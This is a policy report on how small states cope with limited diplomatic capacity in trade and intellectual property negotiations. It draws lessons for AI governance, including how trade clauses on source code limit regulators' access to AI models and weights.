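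Members mostly attributed the largest members' advantage in disputes to legal capacity. *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (2007) reported that 88% of the survey's respondents credited those members' officials, experience, money and private-sector support, while only 48% mentioned market power. These are opinions, but a companion study by Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2008) looked at behaviour. It examined 1,321 investigations into dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices, by 17 members against firms in 33 countries. Members with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge such investigations at the WTO and less likely to be targeted by them in the first place. A competent legal team may therefore protect a country's exporters without filing a complaint.

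Researchers disagree about how much market power matters. Guzman and Simmons reasoned that if poor countries mainly feared retaliation, they would avoid suing powerful ones. If they mainly lacked lawyers, they would save their few complaints for rich countries, where winning is worth more. They found considerable support for the second prediction and none for the first. Bown (2005) studied which affected countries joined disputes between 1995 and 2000, and found that the ability to retaliate, legal capacity and the value of the exports at stake all mattered. The two studies cover different decisions. A country may stay out of a dispute because it cannot enforce a victory, and still choose a rich opponent when it does sue.

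In both cases, governments had already written the rule. Most international texts on AI have no panel to interpret them, so a good legal team would have fewer chances to make up for a poor result in the negotiations.

### What small missions do about it

Small missions usually cope by sharing the work. The least developed countries at the WTO appoint a "focal point" for each major issue, usually an expert from one member's mission who follows the talks, drafts common positions and reports to the others. A group can also get a representative into Green Room meetings that most of its members would never be invited to individually. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd found that negotiators thought single-issue coalitions worked best, because their members wanted the same thing.

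When missions share a spokesperson, that person may favour their own country or fail to report back, and members with no clear position can end up supporting something that harms them. A group that works by consensus has to consult every member before it changes its offer, which is slow when a negotiation is moving quickly. Regional missions, such as the one that several Eastern Caribbean states share in Geneva, have similar problems. Jones and Deere Birkbeck note that better-staffed members can dominate a region's position.

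The cotton campaign shows how much a coalition can achieve. In 2003, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali asked rich countries to end subsidies that depressed the price of their main export. They gained the support of other African states, Brazil, India and outside campaigners. By 2011, according to Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd, the four had a seat in Green Room meetings on agriculture and had received aid for their cotton industries. A deal on the wider trade round seemed impossible without some agreement on cotton. But the four had won no cut in American subsidies. Brazil challenged the same subsidies through the dispute system, won its case and obtained permission to retaliate. In 2014 it accepted $300 million to settle the dispute. Brazil had both experienced trade lawyers and a large market, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

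Small states can also block agreements. *African Agency in Global Trade Governance* describes how African governments and other developing countries vetoed agreement when the EU and Japan tried to add investment and other new subjects to the trade round. A veto is less useful to a small state that wants a new rule, such as one requiring foreign AI developers to report accidents promptly, because it needs other governments to agree.

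A veto can also fail. In 1999, St Lucia and Dominica held up a WTO agenda to protest against threatened American sanctions over the EU's banana import rules, which favoured Caribbean growers. *Ten Types of Small State Diplomacy* describes the protest as effective, at least in the short run, but the WTO authorized sanctions on European goods within months. Under its dispute rules, a request for sanctions goes through unless every member opposes it, so the islands could not block the sanctions by delaying the meeting.

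Other small missions concentrate on one or two subjects. LSE's *The latest UN climate change conference in Warsaw highlighted the role* (2013) reports that vulnerable countries gained by taking extreme positions on issues that mattered greatly to them, while poor countries with moderate aims did better by joining the majority. Weiler, however, found that extreme positions reduced success, so the tactic is probably risky. A government also needs to know its priorities to choose a subject, and most of the negotiators in the interviews on small states did not know theirs.

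Experience is a more promising substitute for a large delegation. The most senior negotiators in Klöck and Castro's data came from tiny delegations, and among developing countries, the smallest delegations to the annual summits also kept the highest share of their members from one meeting to the next. But these delegations are fragile, because a team of two loses half its members when one person changes jobs. Some countries also bring in experts from universities and campaign groups. Klöck and Castro measured who was on the delegations but not what they achieved, so their data don't show how well these methods work.

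The Advisory Centre on WTO Law advises and represents developing countries in disputes at subsidized rates. The Hinrich Foundation's *How can small and resource-constrained missions be supported to participate meaningfully* recommends the Centre, along with shared representation, remote meetings and steady funding, but gives no figures on results. Given the evidence on legal capacity, the Centre should help, but it cannot give a small country a market large enough to retaliate effectively. Its help also became less valuable after the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, because a government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that is unable to hear it.

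A more direct remedy is to pay for more delegates or give them less to do. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, propose both. They estimate that a country needs about 15 delegates to participate properly in a climate summit, though they acknowledge that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Between 2015 and 2023, 31 countries averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105 sent 15 or fewer at least once. By the 2023 summit, only 16 countries sent 15 or fewer, but ten delegations had more than 300 people. Extra funding can bring small delegations up to a workable minimum while large ones keep growing, so Klöck, Baatz and Wendler also suggest cutting the agenda and perhaps capping delegations.

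### When willing members go ahead

African states had helped keep investment out of the trade round, but it returned in a narrower form. In December 2017, groups of WTO members launched talks on several subjects, including procedures for foreign investors, rules for services, and e-commerce, without waiting for every member to agree. Each member can choose whether to join a *plurilateral* negotiation like these.

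Joining the talks gives a small mission another series of meetings on top of the regular committees. Staying out saves that time, but the text may become normal practice anyway, as technical standards can.

Plurilateral talks also weaken the small state's veto. A small state can no longer stop the others from starting, though it can still object if they want to make the result part of WTO law. In February 2024, India and South Africa blocked an investment agreement in this way, although more than 120 members supported it. Many of those supporters were developing countries, so plurilateral talks are not simply clubs for the rich. But India and South Africa are large enough to withstand the pressure of blocking so many governments, and a state with two diplomats in Geneva may not be. In terms of the earlier example about reporting deadlines, willing members now have a better alternative to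 agreement in the full WTO, so threatening to withhold consent gives a small state less leverage.

### How much can three officials cover?

A rough calculation shows what these staff numbers mean in practice. Take a WTO mission with three officials and assume that:

- each works five days a week, giving them 15 working days in total;
- UN bodies, visiting ministers and running the office take 40% of that time, leaving nine days;
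- a meeting lasts half a day, and reading the papers, getting instructions and reporting home take another half day;
- one official attends each meeting;
- the WTO holds 40 meetings that week, the lower of Nordström's figures.

The mission can cover nine of the 40 meetings. The officials could attend 18 if they did no preparation, but they would have little to contribute. They could prepare for and attend 15 if they had no other duties.

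Ten such missions have 90 staff days a week between them. If they divide up all 40 meetings and spend an extra half day on each to brief the others, the work takes 60 days. Together they can cover every meeting, and each mission still has three days for its own concerns. This assumes that the missions trust one another and want similar things, which is often untrue of large groups.

The next example is a hypothetical ministry with two officials for all digital issues, facing the AI calendar from July 2026 to June 2027. Each official works 220 days a year and spends a third of them on AI, which gives about 147 days in total. Each day of meetings again requires a day of preparation and reporting, and each trip takes two days of travel. One official attends each meeting, and nobody in Geneva or New York can help. The ministry belongs to WAICO, receives an invitation to one AI summit, and takes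 part in one regional body. The two UN Dialogue sessions account for four of the meeting days below, and all the other numbers of days and trips are guesses.

| Forum | Meeting days | Trips | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue, including consultations | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| AI summit, including drafting calls | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| WAICO | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| Regional body | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| UNESCO | 4 | 1 | 10 |
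| ITU, including its two new technical groups | 20 | 2 | 44 |
| ISO and IEC standards committees | 30 | 2 | 64 |
| **Total** | **92** | **11** | **206** |

The officials are 59 days short. Covering the first five forums would take 98 days and leave 49 for technical and standards work, which needs 108. The committees that do this work may decide how anyone tests a model, but a sensible minister might well tell the officials to skip most of it, since it produces no declarations and attracts little attention at home. The WTO's small members were also quietest in the technical committees.

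Merging all seven processes would cover only part of the shortfall. If the merged body cut the number of trips from 11 to four and made a quarter of the preparation unnecessary, because the officials no longer had to read several versions of the same principles, they would save 37 days but still be 22 short. Hiring a third official on the same terms would add about 73 days, enough to cover the full shortfall.

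The result depends heavily on preparation time, and papers on frontier AI may take a generalist much longer to read than trade notices. If each day of meetings needed two days of preparation, the whole calendar would take 298 days. The first five forums would use 140 of the 147 days available, leaving seven for all the technical work.

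## Intellectual property: from WIPO to TRIPS to bilateral deals

Intellectual property means legal rights over creations such as inventions, books and brand names. A patent, for example, lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed period. Small states struggled at the WTO even though most of the bargaining took place inside one organization. In intellectual property, governments have also moved the bargaining between organizations several times. These moves began in the 1980s, long enough ago to see which ones changed states' legal duties and which changed only the wording of declarations.

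### The move to the trade talks

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, administers most of the older intellectual property treaties. By the mid-1980s there were about eighteen, and each state could choose which to join. The main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, obliged governments to treat foreign inventors at least as well as their own, but let them decide which inventions could be patented and for how long. Many developing countries refused to grant patents on medicines to keep prices down. American companies called the resulting copies piracy, though Sell (2003) notes in *Private Power, Public Law* that much of this copying was legal at the time.

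Developing countries had a majority at WIPO and wanted looser intellectual property rules, and WIPO could not punish a state that broke a treaty. The United States, Japan and the European Community wanted tighter rules, so they put intellectual property on the agenda of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that ran from 1986 to 1994 and created the WTO. There they could offer access to their markets in exchange for tighter rules, and members could use tariffs to enforce the resulting agreement.

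Companies did much of the early drafting. The heads of twelve American firms, including Pfizer, IBM and Monsanto, formed a lobbying group called the Intellectual Property Committee. In 1988 the committee and its counterparts in Europe and Japan gave the trade secretariat a proposal based on the existing laws of industrialized countries. Six years later, governments signed the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). Sell finds that the agreement closely matched what the twelve firms had asked for.

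Sell does not think money alone explains this. The companies understood a technical subject better than the officials did, and they presented their own losses as a national trade problem. American officials had not always seen it that way, and until about 1982 they were fairly lax about enforcing patents and copyrights at home. Some of the same firms also failed elsewhere in the talks. Pfizer, for example, helped lead the campaign for strong rules on foreign investment but was disappointed with the agreement on them. The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, by the legal scholar Peter Drahos with John Braithwaite, puts more weight on coercion. It argues that a small group captured American trade policy and that US trade power then crushed developing countries' resistance.

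TRIPS requires every WTO member to grant patents for twenty years in nearly all fields of technology, including medicines. It also sets minimum terms for copyright and requires governments to enforce these rights in their courts and at their borders. A member that ignores a WTO ruling on these duties may face higher tariffs on unrelated goods such as shoes or fruit. Sell quotes a former American trade official, by then working for the drug industry, who acknowledged that TRIPS "does not include a bill of rights for users of innovation".

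Developing countries signed TRIPS even though they mostly import inventions, partly because few of them could follow the talks closely. In *The TRIPS Implementation Game*, Carolyn Deere (who wrote the later WTO studies as Deere Birkbeck) estimates that no more than twenty had the staff and expertise to do so. Those that did, such as Brazil and India, came under trade pressure. In 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines.

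The other part was a bargain. Rich countries promised better access for farm and textile exports, and negotiators combined all the agreements into a single package that each state had to accept or reject as a whole. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a state that rejected the package would have lost the tariff promises the two had made under it. In terms of the example about reporting deadlines, this made the weak states' alternative worse. Most developing countries also had to apply TRIPS from 2000, while rich countries could keep about half of their textile quotas until 2005.

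This fits poorly with Benvenisti and Downs's expectation that broad negotiations help weak states by letting them trade votes across subjects. Strong states can also trade across subjects, and in the Uruguay Round they had more to offer.

### Bilateral deals and a failed club

TRIPS did not satisfy the companies for long. Developing countries resisted stricter rules at both WIPO and the WTO, and the legal scholar Laurence Helfer observed in 2007 that lawmaking in the two organizations had nearly stopped. But TRIPS sets only minimum standards, so any two governments can agree to stricter clauses, which negotiators call "TRIPS-plus".

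The free trade agreement that the United States and Morocco signed in 2004 contains many of them:

| Subject | TRIPS minimum | US–Morocco agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a patent | 20 years from the application | 20 years, plus extra time to make up for unreasonable official delays |
| Plants and animals | States may refuse patents, but must protect plant varieties in some way | States must allow patents |
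| New uses of a known medicine | States may refuse patents | States must allow patents |
| Trial data that a drug company gives to regulators | Protection from unfair commercial use, for no set period | At least five years in which competitors cannot rely on the data |
| Imports of a patented product that its owner sold more cheaply abroad | Each state decides | The patent owner can block them |
| Copyright in a book | The author's life plus 50 years | The author's life plus 70 years |

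The clause on trial data can delay cheap copies of a medicine even when the medicine has no patent. A company normally gets a copy approved by showing that it is equivalent to the original. If the company cannot rely on the original trials, it has to repeat them or wait.

Morocco got better access to the American market in return. TRIPS generally requires a WTO member that gives one country's citizens stronger protection to extend it to the citizens of all other members, so companies from other countries benefited from Morocco's concessions without offering it anything. A series of bilateral deals can therefore raise the standard almost everywhere, and the next multilateral talks start from that higher standard. *Back to Bilateralism?* describes these deals as a way to take back what developing countries had gained in TRIPS, and suggests that TRIPS may have been only a pause in a much older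 American practice of bargaining with one country at a time.

Two later episodes show how much the clauses depended on American politics. In 2007 a new majority in Congress got the administration to soften the medicine clauses in agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement, in 2017, the remaining governments suspended many of its strictest intellectual property clauses, which suggests they had not wanted them for their own sake.

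Rich countries also tried negotiating in a smaller group. From 2008 to 2010, the United States, the EU, Japan and eight other governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which would have strengthened enforcement at borders, in courts and online. China, India and Brazil did not take part. Morocco, which already had its agreement with the United States, was the only African participant. The plan was probably for a few willing governments to set a standard that others would later have to accept.

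A club of states can exclude weaker ones from negotiations, but its members still have to get the agreement through their own parliaments. ACTA's negotiators kept official drafts secret until April 2010, but leaked versions had circulated for two years, and critics warned that the agreement would make internet companies police their users. Large protests began in Poland in January 2012 and spread across Europe. That July the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it. India and China had objected to ACTA at the WTO, but the decisive opposition came from European voters, who were worried more about their own freedoms than about poor countries.

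### What developing countries did in other forums

Developing countries and campaign groups that disliked TRIPS raised intellectual property in organizations dealing with health, biodiversity, food and human rights. They hoped to establish new principles among officials who cared about medicines or farming, then use those principles to reinterpret or revise the trade rules. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, emphasizes this strategy and its effects on national implementation and international politics.

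The best-known result came in health. In 1998, drug companies sued the South African government over a law intended to make medicines cheaper. Thirty-nine companies were involved by the time they dropped the case in April 2001, after an international outcry. Forman (2008) argues in *"Rights" and wrongs* that the case and the public anger transformed the global approach to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, and credits human rights arguments combined with social action. Also in April 2001, African governments asked the WTO council responsible for TRIPS to hold a special session on medicines. That October, letters containing anthrax killed several people in the United States, and American officials threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic, which made it harder for them to tell poorer governments not to do the same.

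WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health in November 2001. It confirmed that each government can decide when to issue a *compulsory licence*, which lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent. It also gave the least developed countries until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines, and WTO members later extended that deadline to 2033.

The declaration's practical effects are harder to judge. Deere counts fewer than fifteen governments that had issued a compulsory licence by the end of 2007, though others, including Brazil, obtained discounts by threatening to issue one. The price of AIDS medicines fell enormously, but much of the fall came from Indian manufacturers, which could copy the medicines because India did not have to patent them until 2005. In 2003, WTO members agreed to let countries without drug factories import copies made under a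 compulsory licence elsewhere, but the formal amendment to TRIPS took effect only in 2017. Between those years, the system produced one set of shipments, from Canada to Rwanda. The declaration gave governments legal security, but most still needed suppliers, money and lawyers to use it.

The other new forums had mixed results. The crop seed treaty that Raustiala and Victor describe created a working system for sharing seeds. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, negotiated under the biodiversity convention, requires its parties to ensure that companies and researchers get consent before using another party's genetic resources and share the benefits. But the United States, home to many of the largest biotechnology companies, belongs to neither the convention nor the protocol. In human rights, a UN expert body warned in 2000 that TRIPS could conflict with rights to food and health, which gave campaigners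 an argument but did not change any state's obligations.

Developing countries also went back to WIPO. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil proposed that it pay more attention to development, and in 2007 its members adopted a Development Agenda of 45 recommendations. WIPO set up a committee to oversee them and promised to give advice suited to each country's needs, including on the exceptions in TRIPS. None of the recommendations binds a state, but they could still matter a good deal because many poor countries rely on WIPO's advice when they write their laws.

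The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 binds its parties to let organizations make books in formats such as braille or audio for blind people and exchange them across borders. Blind people could read only a small share of published books at the time, partly because copyright law often prevented charities from making accessible copies or sending them abroad. The World Blind Union drafted a treaty, and Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed it at WIPO in 2009. A library in Spain can now send a recording to a reader in Uruguay, where a charity might once have had to record the same book again. The treaty took effect in 2016, and the EU and the United States have since joined. It asked relatively little of rich countries, and few politicians wanted to oppose a campaign by blind readers.

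The talks on genetic resources were much slower. WIPO's committee on the subject first met in 2001, and members adopted a treaty in May 2024. It requires patent applicants to disclose where the genetic material behind an invention came from, and which indigenous people supplied any traditional knowledge it is based on. This should help a government notice when a foreign company patents something derived from a local plant. But the treaty takes effect only after fifteen ratifications, does not itself entitle anyone to a share of the profits, and does not let a state cancel a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose. Some countries already had stricter disclosure laws.

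These gains are still hard to explain by power alone. Baumgaertner makes this argument about health and biodiversity in *Patents Power and Rhetoric*, and proposes examining how existing rules interact with public argument. The Doha campaign fits this well, because developing countries had a text that already mentioned public health and the drug companies looked terrible in public. But arguments about fairness were also available on genetic resources, where they took more than two decades to produce a fairly weak treaty.

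### Stricter law than TRIPS required

Exceptions help only the states that use them. Over a third of the WTO's 106 developing members wrote a broad range of TRIPS-plus provisions into their national laws, according to Deere's *The TRIPS Implementation Game*. More than half of these were least developed countries, which had the most to gain from weaker rules.

The most striking case is Francophone Africa, where sixteen states belonged to the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI) and shared a common intellectual property law, the Bangui Agreement. They revised it in 1999 to comply with TRIPS. Twelve of the sixteen were least developed countries and had until at least 2006 to comply, but the revised agreement bound them too when it took effect in 2002. *La mise en application de l'Accord sur les ADPIC en Afrique francophone* (Deere, 2009) shows that the revision went beyond TRIPS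 by extending copyright to seventy years after the author's death, limiting the grounds for compulsory licences and requiring members to join a strict international convention on plant varieties.

It also restricted imports of patented products from outside the group. In 2002 a tablet of Combivir, an AIDS medicine, cost $1.96 in Togo, $0.94 in Senegal and $0.65 in India. Under the revised agreement, Togo could import it from Senegal but not from India, so it paid 45% more than it might have for the Indian tablets. TRIPS would have allowed the Indian imports.

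OAPI's secretariat had hired the organization's first director-general to draft the new text before the deadline for other candidates to apply. He worked with the secretariat and took contributions from WIPO, the French patent office and UPOV, the organization that runs the plant convention. The secretariat sent drafts to national patent offices, some of which had only three staff, and called several meetings of experts. Deere found no record of written comments from any government, and no formal negotiation between states. Four members were dealing with civil war or political upheaval. Most members had one or two diplomats in Geneva for all WTO business, and five had none.

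The outside advisers had interests of their own. UPOV stood to gain sixteen new members at once from the Bangui revision, when only eleven countries, none of them developing, had ratified its 1991 convention. WIPO and the French office supplied training and money, which the national offices wanted to keep. Even the WTO's secretariat, when it reviewed the trade policies of four of the least developed members in the 1990s, did not mention that they had extra time to apply TRIPS. When Deere interviewed the heads of three national offices in 2006, none knew that the WTO had extended the general deadline to 2013.

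Other advisers recommended using the exceptions, but they came late and had less to offer. The campaign group RAFI learned of the text a week before ministers signed it. African officials at a biodiversity meeting faxed their governments, urging them not to sign. The Organization of African Unity had a model law that protected farmers' rights to save and exchange seeds, but its supporters lost time looking for money to translate it into French. In 2001 Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, brought together 13 ministers and 30 officials, who called for changes to the agreement. But the national patent offices still dealt with OAPI and followed its secretariat.

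Raustiala and Victor found that developing countries could gain from a second forum because different officials attended it. In this case, sending different officials to different forums hurt them. Agriculture and environment officials supported one position on seeds at the African and biodiversity talks, while patent officials from the same governments accepted the opposite position at OAPI. Members had also pooled their resources in OAPI's secretariat, which had about 25 specialists and its own income, so they left the work to it and were then unable to check what it did.

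Members may have signed because they had assessed their own needs, because powerful outsiders pressed them, or because they expected the text to have little practical effect. Deere thinks each of these simpler explanations is partly true, but none is enough by itself. Trade preferences gave members a reason to avoid offending Washington, but the United States had not singled out any of them for sanctions over intellectual property. She thinks outside advice and training were decisive, as was members' practice of leaving decisions to OAPI. The history of French rule makes the region unusual, so other poor countries may be less dependent on outside experts. But Deere's wider study also supports her explanation, since the countries most involved in the TRIPS talks later made the most targeted use of its exceptions. Some of these, such as Brazil and India, also had larger bureaucracies and drug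 industries, which probably explains part of the difference.

OAPI's members amended the Bangui Agreement in 2015, but Kahn (2025) reports in *Guide to the new patent and utility model system for OAPI members* that the new patent rules took effect only in January 2025. According to *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation* (2024), the WTO still gives the least developed countries extra time to apply TRIPS.

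### Which moves changed states' duties

The main moves compare as follows:

| Move | Time taken | Effect on binding duties | What made it possible, or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From WIPO to TRIPS | 8 years of talks | Large new duties for nearly every developing country | Market access, tariff threats and corporate expertise |
| US–Morocco agreement | 17 months to signature | Stricter duties, mostly for Morocco | Access to the American market |
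| ACTA | Nearly 5 years from announcement to rejection | None, because it never took effect | European protests and a parliamentary vote |
| Doha Declaration | 7 months | More time for the poorest states; confirmation of existing exceptions for the rest | A united African group, campaigners and a public health crisis |
| WIPO Development Agenda | 3 years | None for states | A majority of WIPO's members |
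| Marrakesh Treaty | 4 years to adoption, 7 to take effect | Required exceptions to copyright | A ready draft and a narrow demand |
| Treaty on genetic resources | 23 years to adoption | A duty to require disclosure, once in force | A persistent coalition and concessions on penalties |

Strong states obtained new duties that other governments had to carry out, mostly at their own expense, while weak states mostly obtained exceptions, extra time or statements of principle. Weak states did best when they asked for something specific that cost rich countries little, and when people inside those countries supported them. They also needed someone to write the text, which the World Blind Union did for the Marrakesh Treaty, as the corporate committee had done for TRIPS.

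Weak states were also fairly good at blocking, as the standstill at WIPO and the WTO shows. But blocking encouraged rich countries to negotiate bilaterally, where a small country had no coalition to rely on. Drezner's view that bilateral deals undermined Doha is therefore reasonable for countries like Morocco that signed them, but less persuasive for many of the poorest countries, which never signed one. OAPI's members lost much of Doha's benefit through their own regional law.

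A single forum can also harm weak states. TRIPS was the most centralized arrangement intellectual property has ever had, and it was also their largest defeat. Rabitz finds that the number of institutions dealing with patents has grown steadily since then, and attributes the growth to both industrialized and developing countries. The extra forums let developing countries recover part of what they had lost, but also let rich countries take more, usually faster.

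### Where the comparison with AI fails

Patent rules move wealth between countries. In 2002 the World Bank estimated that applying TRIPS would cost China a net $5.1 billion a year, India $903 million and Brazil $530 million, as Deere reports in *The TRIPS Implementation Game*. In 2005 developing countries paid a net $17 billion in royalties and licence fees, mostly to owners in rich countries, though TRIPS was responsible for only some of this. A government that imported nearly all its technology could reasonably decide it would be better off with weaker patents, whatever its neighbours did.

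AI safety rules may protect everyone, including states that had no part in drafting them, which is much less likely with patent rules. If an American developer discovers before release that its model can break into hospital networks, and fixes the problem, hospitals in Togo are safer too, even though Togo neither wrote the rule nor paid for the test. To show that well-resourced states have used their influence at others' expense, we therefore need evidence about what a safety norm contains and whom it protects, as well as who drafted it.

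Governments' preferences on AI safety may also be the reverse of their preferences on patents. Strong states wanted strict patent rules and changed forums to get them, while weak states wanted exceptions. In AI, a government with leading developers may want lenient safety rules because its own companies bear most of the cost, while a state with no developers loses little from strict ones. A strong state might therefore change forums to lower safety standards.

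The tactics that helped weak states with patents would then be less useful. A government can use an exception alone, for example by importing a cheap copy of a medicine, but it needs other governments to create a new duty. Blocking a new patent agreement preserved a freedom that developing countries valued, but blocking an AI safety agreement would let AI developers carry on as before. Talks as slow as those on genetic resources would also do more harm in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

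AI safety differs from intellectual property, but some safety rules could also redistribute wealth and power. Security rules that stop companies from publishing model weights might leave poorer countries paying for access to foreign systems. Expensive testing requirements could protect the largest developers from new competitors. Tests that cover only English might miss dangers in other languages. On these questions, the drafter's interests matter much as they did in TRIPS.

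Deere's findings about advice probably apply to AI better than those about royalties. A small ministry may well ask a foreign government, a company or an international organization to help write its AI law, and those advisers may leave out options that don't suit them. The closest parallel is trade agreements that restrict governments' access to source code, because these make AI rules part of the same bargain over market access.

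## Trade clauses that limit access to source code

Since about 2015, many trade agreements have included a clause that stops governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, as a condition of entering their market. The negotiators mostly had ordinary software in mind, but the clause also limits how a government can examine an AI model before people start using it. Governments usually accept the clause as part of a larger tariff deal, much as Morocco accepted stricter patents.

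### What governments may not demand

The best-known of these clauses is article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020 (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). None of the three governments may require a company from either of the other two countries to hand over or give access to its source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers products that contain the software, such as a hospital scanner.

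The same protection applies to any algorithm "expressed in that source code". The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem" or get a result. This definition would include, for example, a formula for ranking job applicants.

Under an exception, regulators and courts can order a company to keep its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect it from leaks. Code disclosed this way can still be a trade secret. The digital chapter also doesn't cover government procurement, meaning what a government buys for itself. Elsewhere, the USMCA has general exceptions, such as for measures necessary to protect health, but a government relying on one might have to show that no less intrusive test would have worked.

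AI models fit this wording badly, because most of what a model can do is in its weights rather than its source code. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but the weights are produced by training and can't be read as instructions, so they are probably not source code. On that reading, the USMCA lets a government demand them. A developer could reply that the weights are part of the sequence of steps the code carries out, and so part of a protected algorithm.

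The three governments are reviewing the agreement and could settle the point. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change. ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter.

### A health ministry inspects a model

A small state's health ministry might want to inspect an American frontier model before using it to advise callers on whether they need an ambulance. What the ministry can demand depends on which version of the source code clause its government has signed.

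Cambodia accepted a newer version of the clause in October 2025. The text in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* bars Cambodia from making American companies provide "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. It has nearly the same exception for regulators as the USMCA, but no exemption for procurement.

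| The ministry's demand | USMCA wording | Cambodian wording |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, as a term of its own purchase | Allowed | Unclear, since a company that loses one contract can still do business in the country |
| Source code from every developer before any clinic may use a model | Barred | Barred |
| Source code for an inspection of one particular model before launch | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
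| Source code after a caller gets dangerous advice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weights from every developer before launch | Unclear, but probably allowed | Probably barred as "proprietary knowledge" |
| Weights after a caller gets dangerous advice | Probably allowed | Unclear, since the exception mentions only source code and algorithms |
| A test of the finished model through the interface that customers use | Allowed | Probably allowed, though a developer could call this access to "a particular technology" |

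A tribunal might disagree with any of these readings. The strangest result is that, after an accident, an investigator could get the code but perhaps not the weights, which would usually reveal more. This is because the newer wording extends the ban to all proprietary knowledge without widening the exception. The ministry's best answer is that an order in an investigation is not a condition for doing business, so the ban never applied.

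The exception lets a "regulatory body" obtain a company's code, but it is unclear whether that body can share it with a university or a foreign testing institute. Regulators with no AI engineers of their own most need that outside help, so the exception is least useful to the states with the smallest staffs.

### Into the WTO talks and out again

Japan and Mongolia agreed on an early version of the clause in 2015. The Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016 included another, which the remaining eleven governments kept after the United States left. Their version covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* notes that the USMCA's digital chapter builds on the Pacific one. The USMCA's source code clause dropped both limits, extended coverage to algorithms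 and added the exception for regulators.

In January 2019, 76 WTO members agreed to turn the plurilateral talks on e-commerce into formal negotiations. The United States proposed a source-code clause that closely followed the USMCA's. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for that clause and for proposed rules on moving and storing data across borders. The Biden administration's trade office said governments, including its own, needed room to work out how to regulate technology companies. Business groups and many members of Congress protested, while critics of the companies welcomed the change.

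In July 2024, Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published a text without the clause. It covers subjects such as electronic signatures, consumer protection and customs duties on digital transmissions. About ninety members had taken part by then, but the United States did not back even this narrower text.

Small states that disliked the source code clause avoided it at the WTO, but there is little sign that their bargaining was the reason. The United States, the clause's strongest supporter, had withdrawn its support because of a domestic dispute. After the 2024 election it supported the clause again, this time negotiating with one partner at a time.

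### Ten deals since October 2025

CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, quotes the clause from all ten of the "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" that the United States had concluded by August 2026. The exceptions vary considerably:

| Partner | Signed | Exempts procurement? | Exceptions beyond procurement and investigations |
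|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | October 2025 | Yes | Commercial contracts, critical infrastructure, changes to code that the law requires, financial stability |
| Cambodia | October 2025 | No | None |
| El Salvador | Early 2026 | No | None |
| Guatemala | Early 2026 | No | None |
| Argentina | Early 2026 | Yes | None |
| Bangladesh | Early 2026 | Yes | Commercial contracts |
| Taiwan | Early 2026 | No | None |
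| Indonesia | February 2026 | Yes | None |
| Ecuador | March 2026 | Yes | None |
| Jordan | By August 2026 | No | None |

According to CCIA's commentary, most of the agreements include the procurement exemption, but only five of the texts it quotes do. CCIA quotes no source-code clause from the looser American frameworks with the EU, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. This only weakly supports the idea that bigger markets can refuse more, because the frameworks are preliminary and the EU and Britain accepted a similar clause in their 2020 trade agreement with each other.

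More partners may follow. In November 2026 the United States and Thailand signed a joint statement that their talks had concluded in substance, with the full agreement still to come, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026). The next day President Trump announced a deal with the Philippines but gave no details, Reuters reported in *Trump says US has concluded 'very big trade deal' with Philippines* (2026).

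The USMCA clause binds the United States as well as its partners, but in the ten newer deals only the partner promises not to demand technology. The Taiwanese text comes closest to a promise in return, with both sides affirming that the American authorities have no such measures in place.

Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States on the same day in Kuala Lumpur, and Malaysia did much better. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) has six exceptions to its limits on source code access, while Cambodia's agreement has one. Malaysia can require access to software that runs critical infrastructure, which might include an emergency phone line. It probably did not have to invent these exceptions, since two of them repeat the Pacific agreement almost word for word and a third develops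 an exclusion in it. Malaysia belongs to that agreement and Cambodia does not. Earlier work in one forum seems to have given Malaysian negotiators language they could use in another. But Malaysia also has a much larger economy, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much that experience helped.

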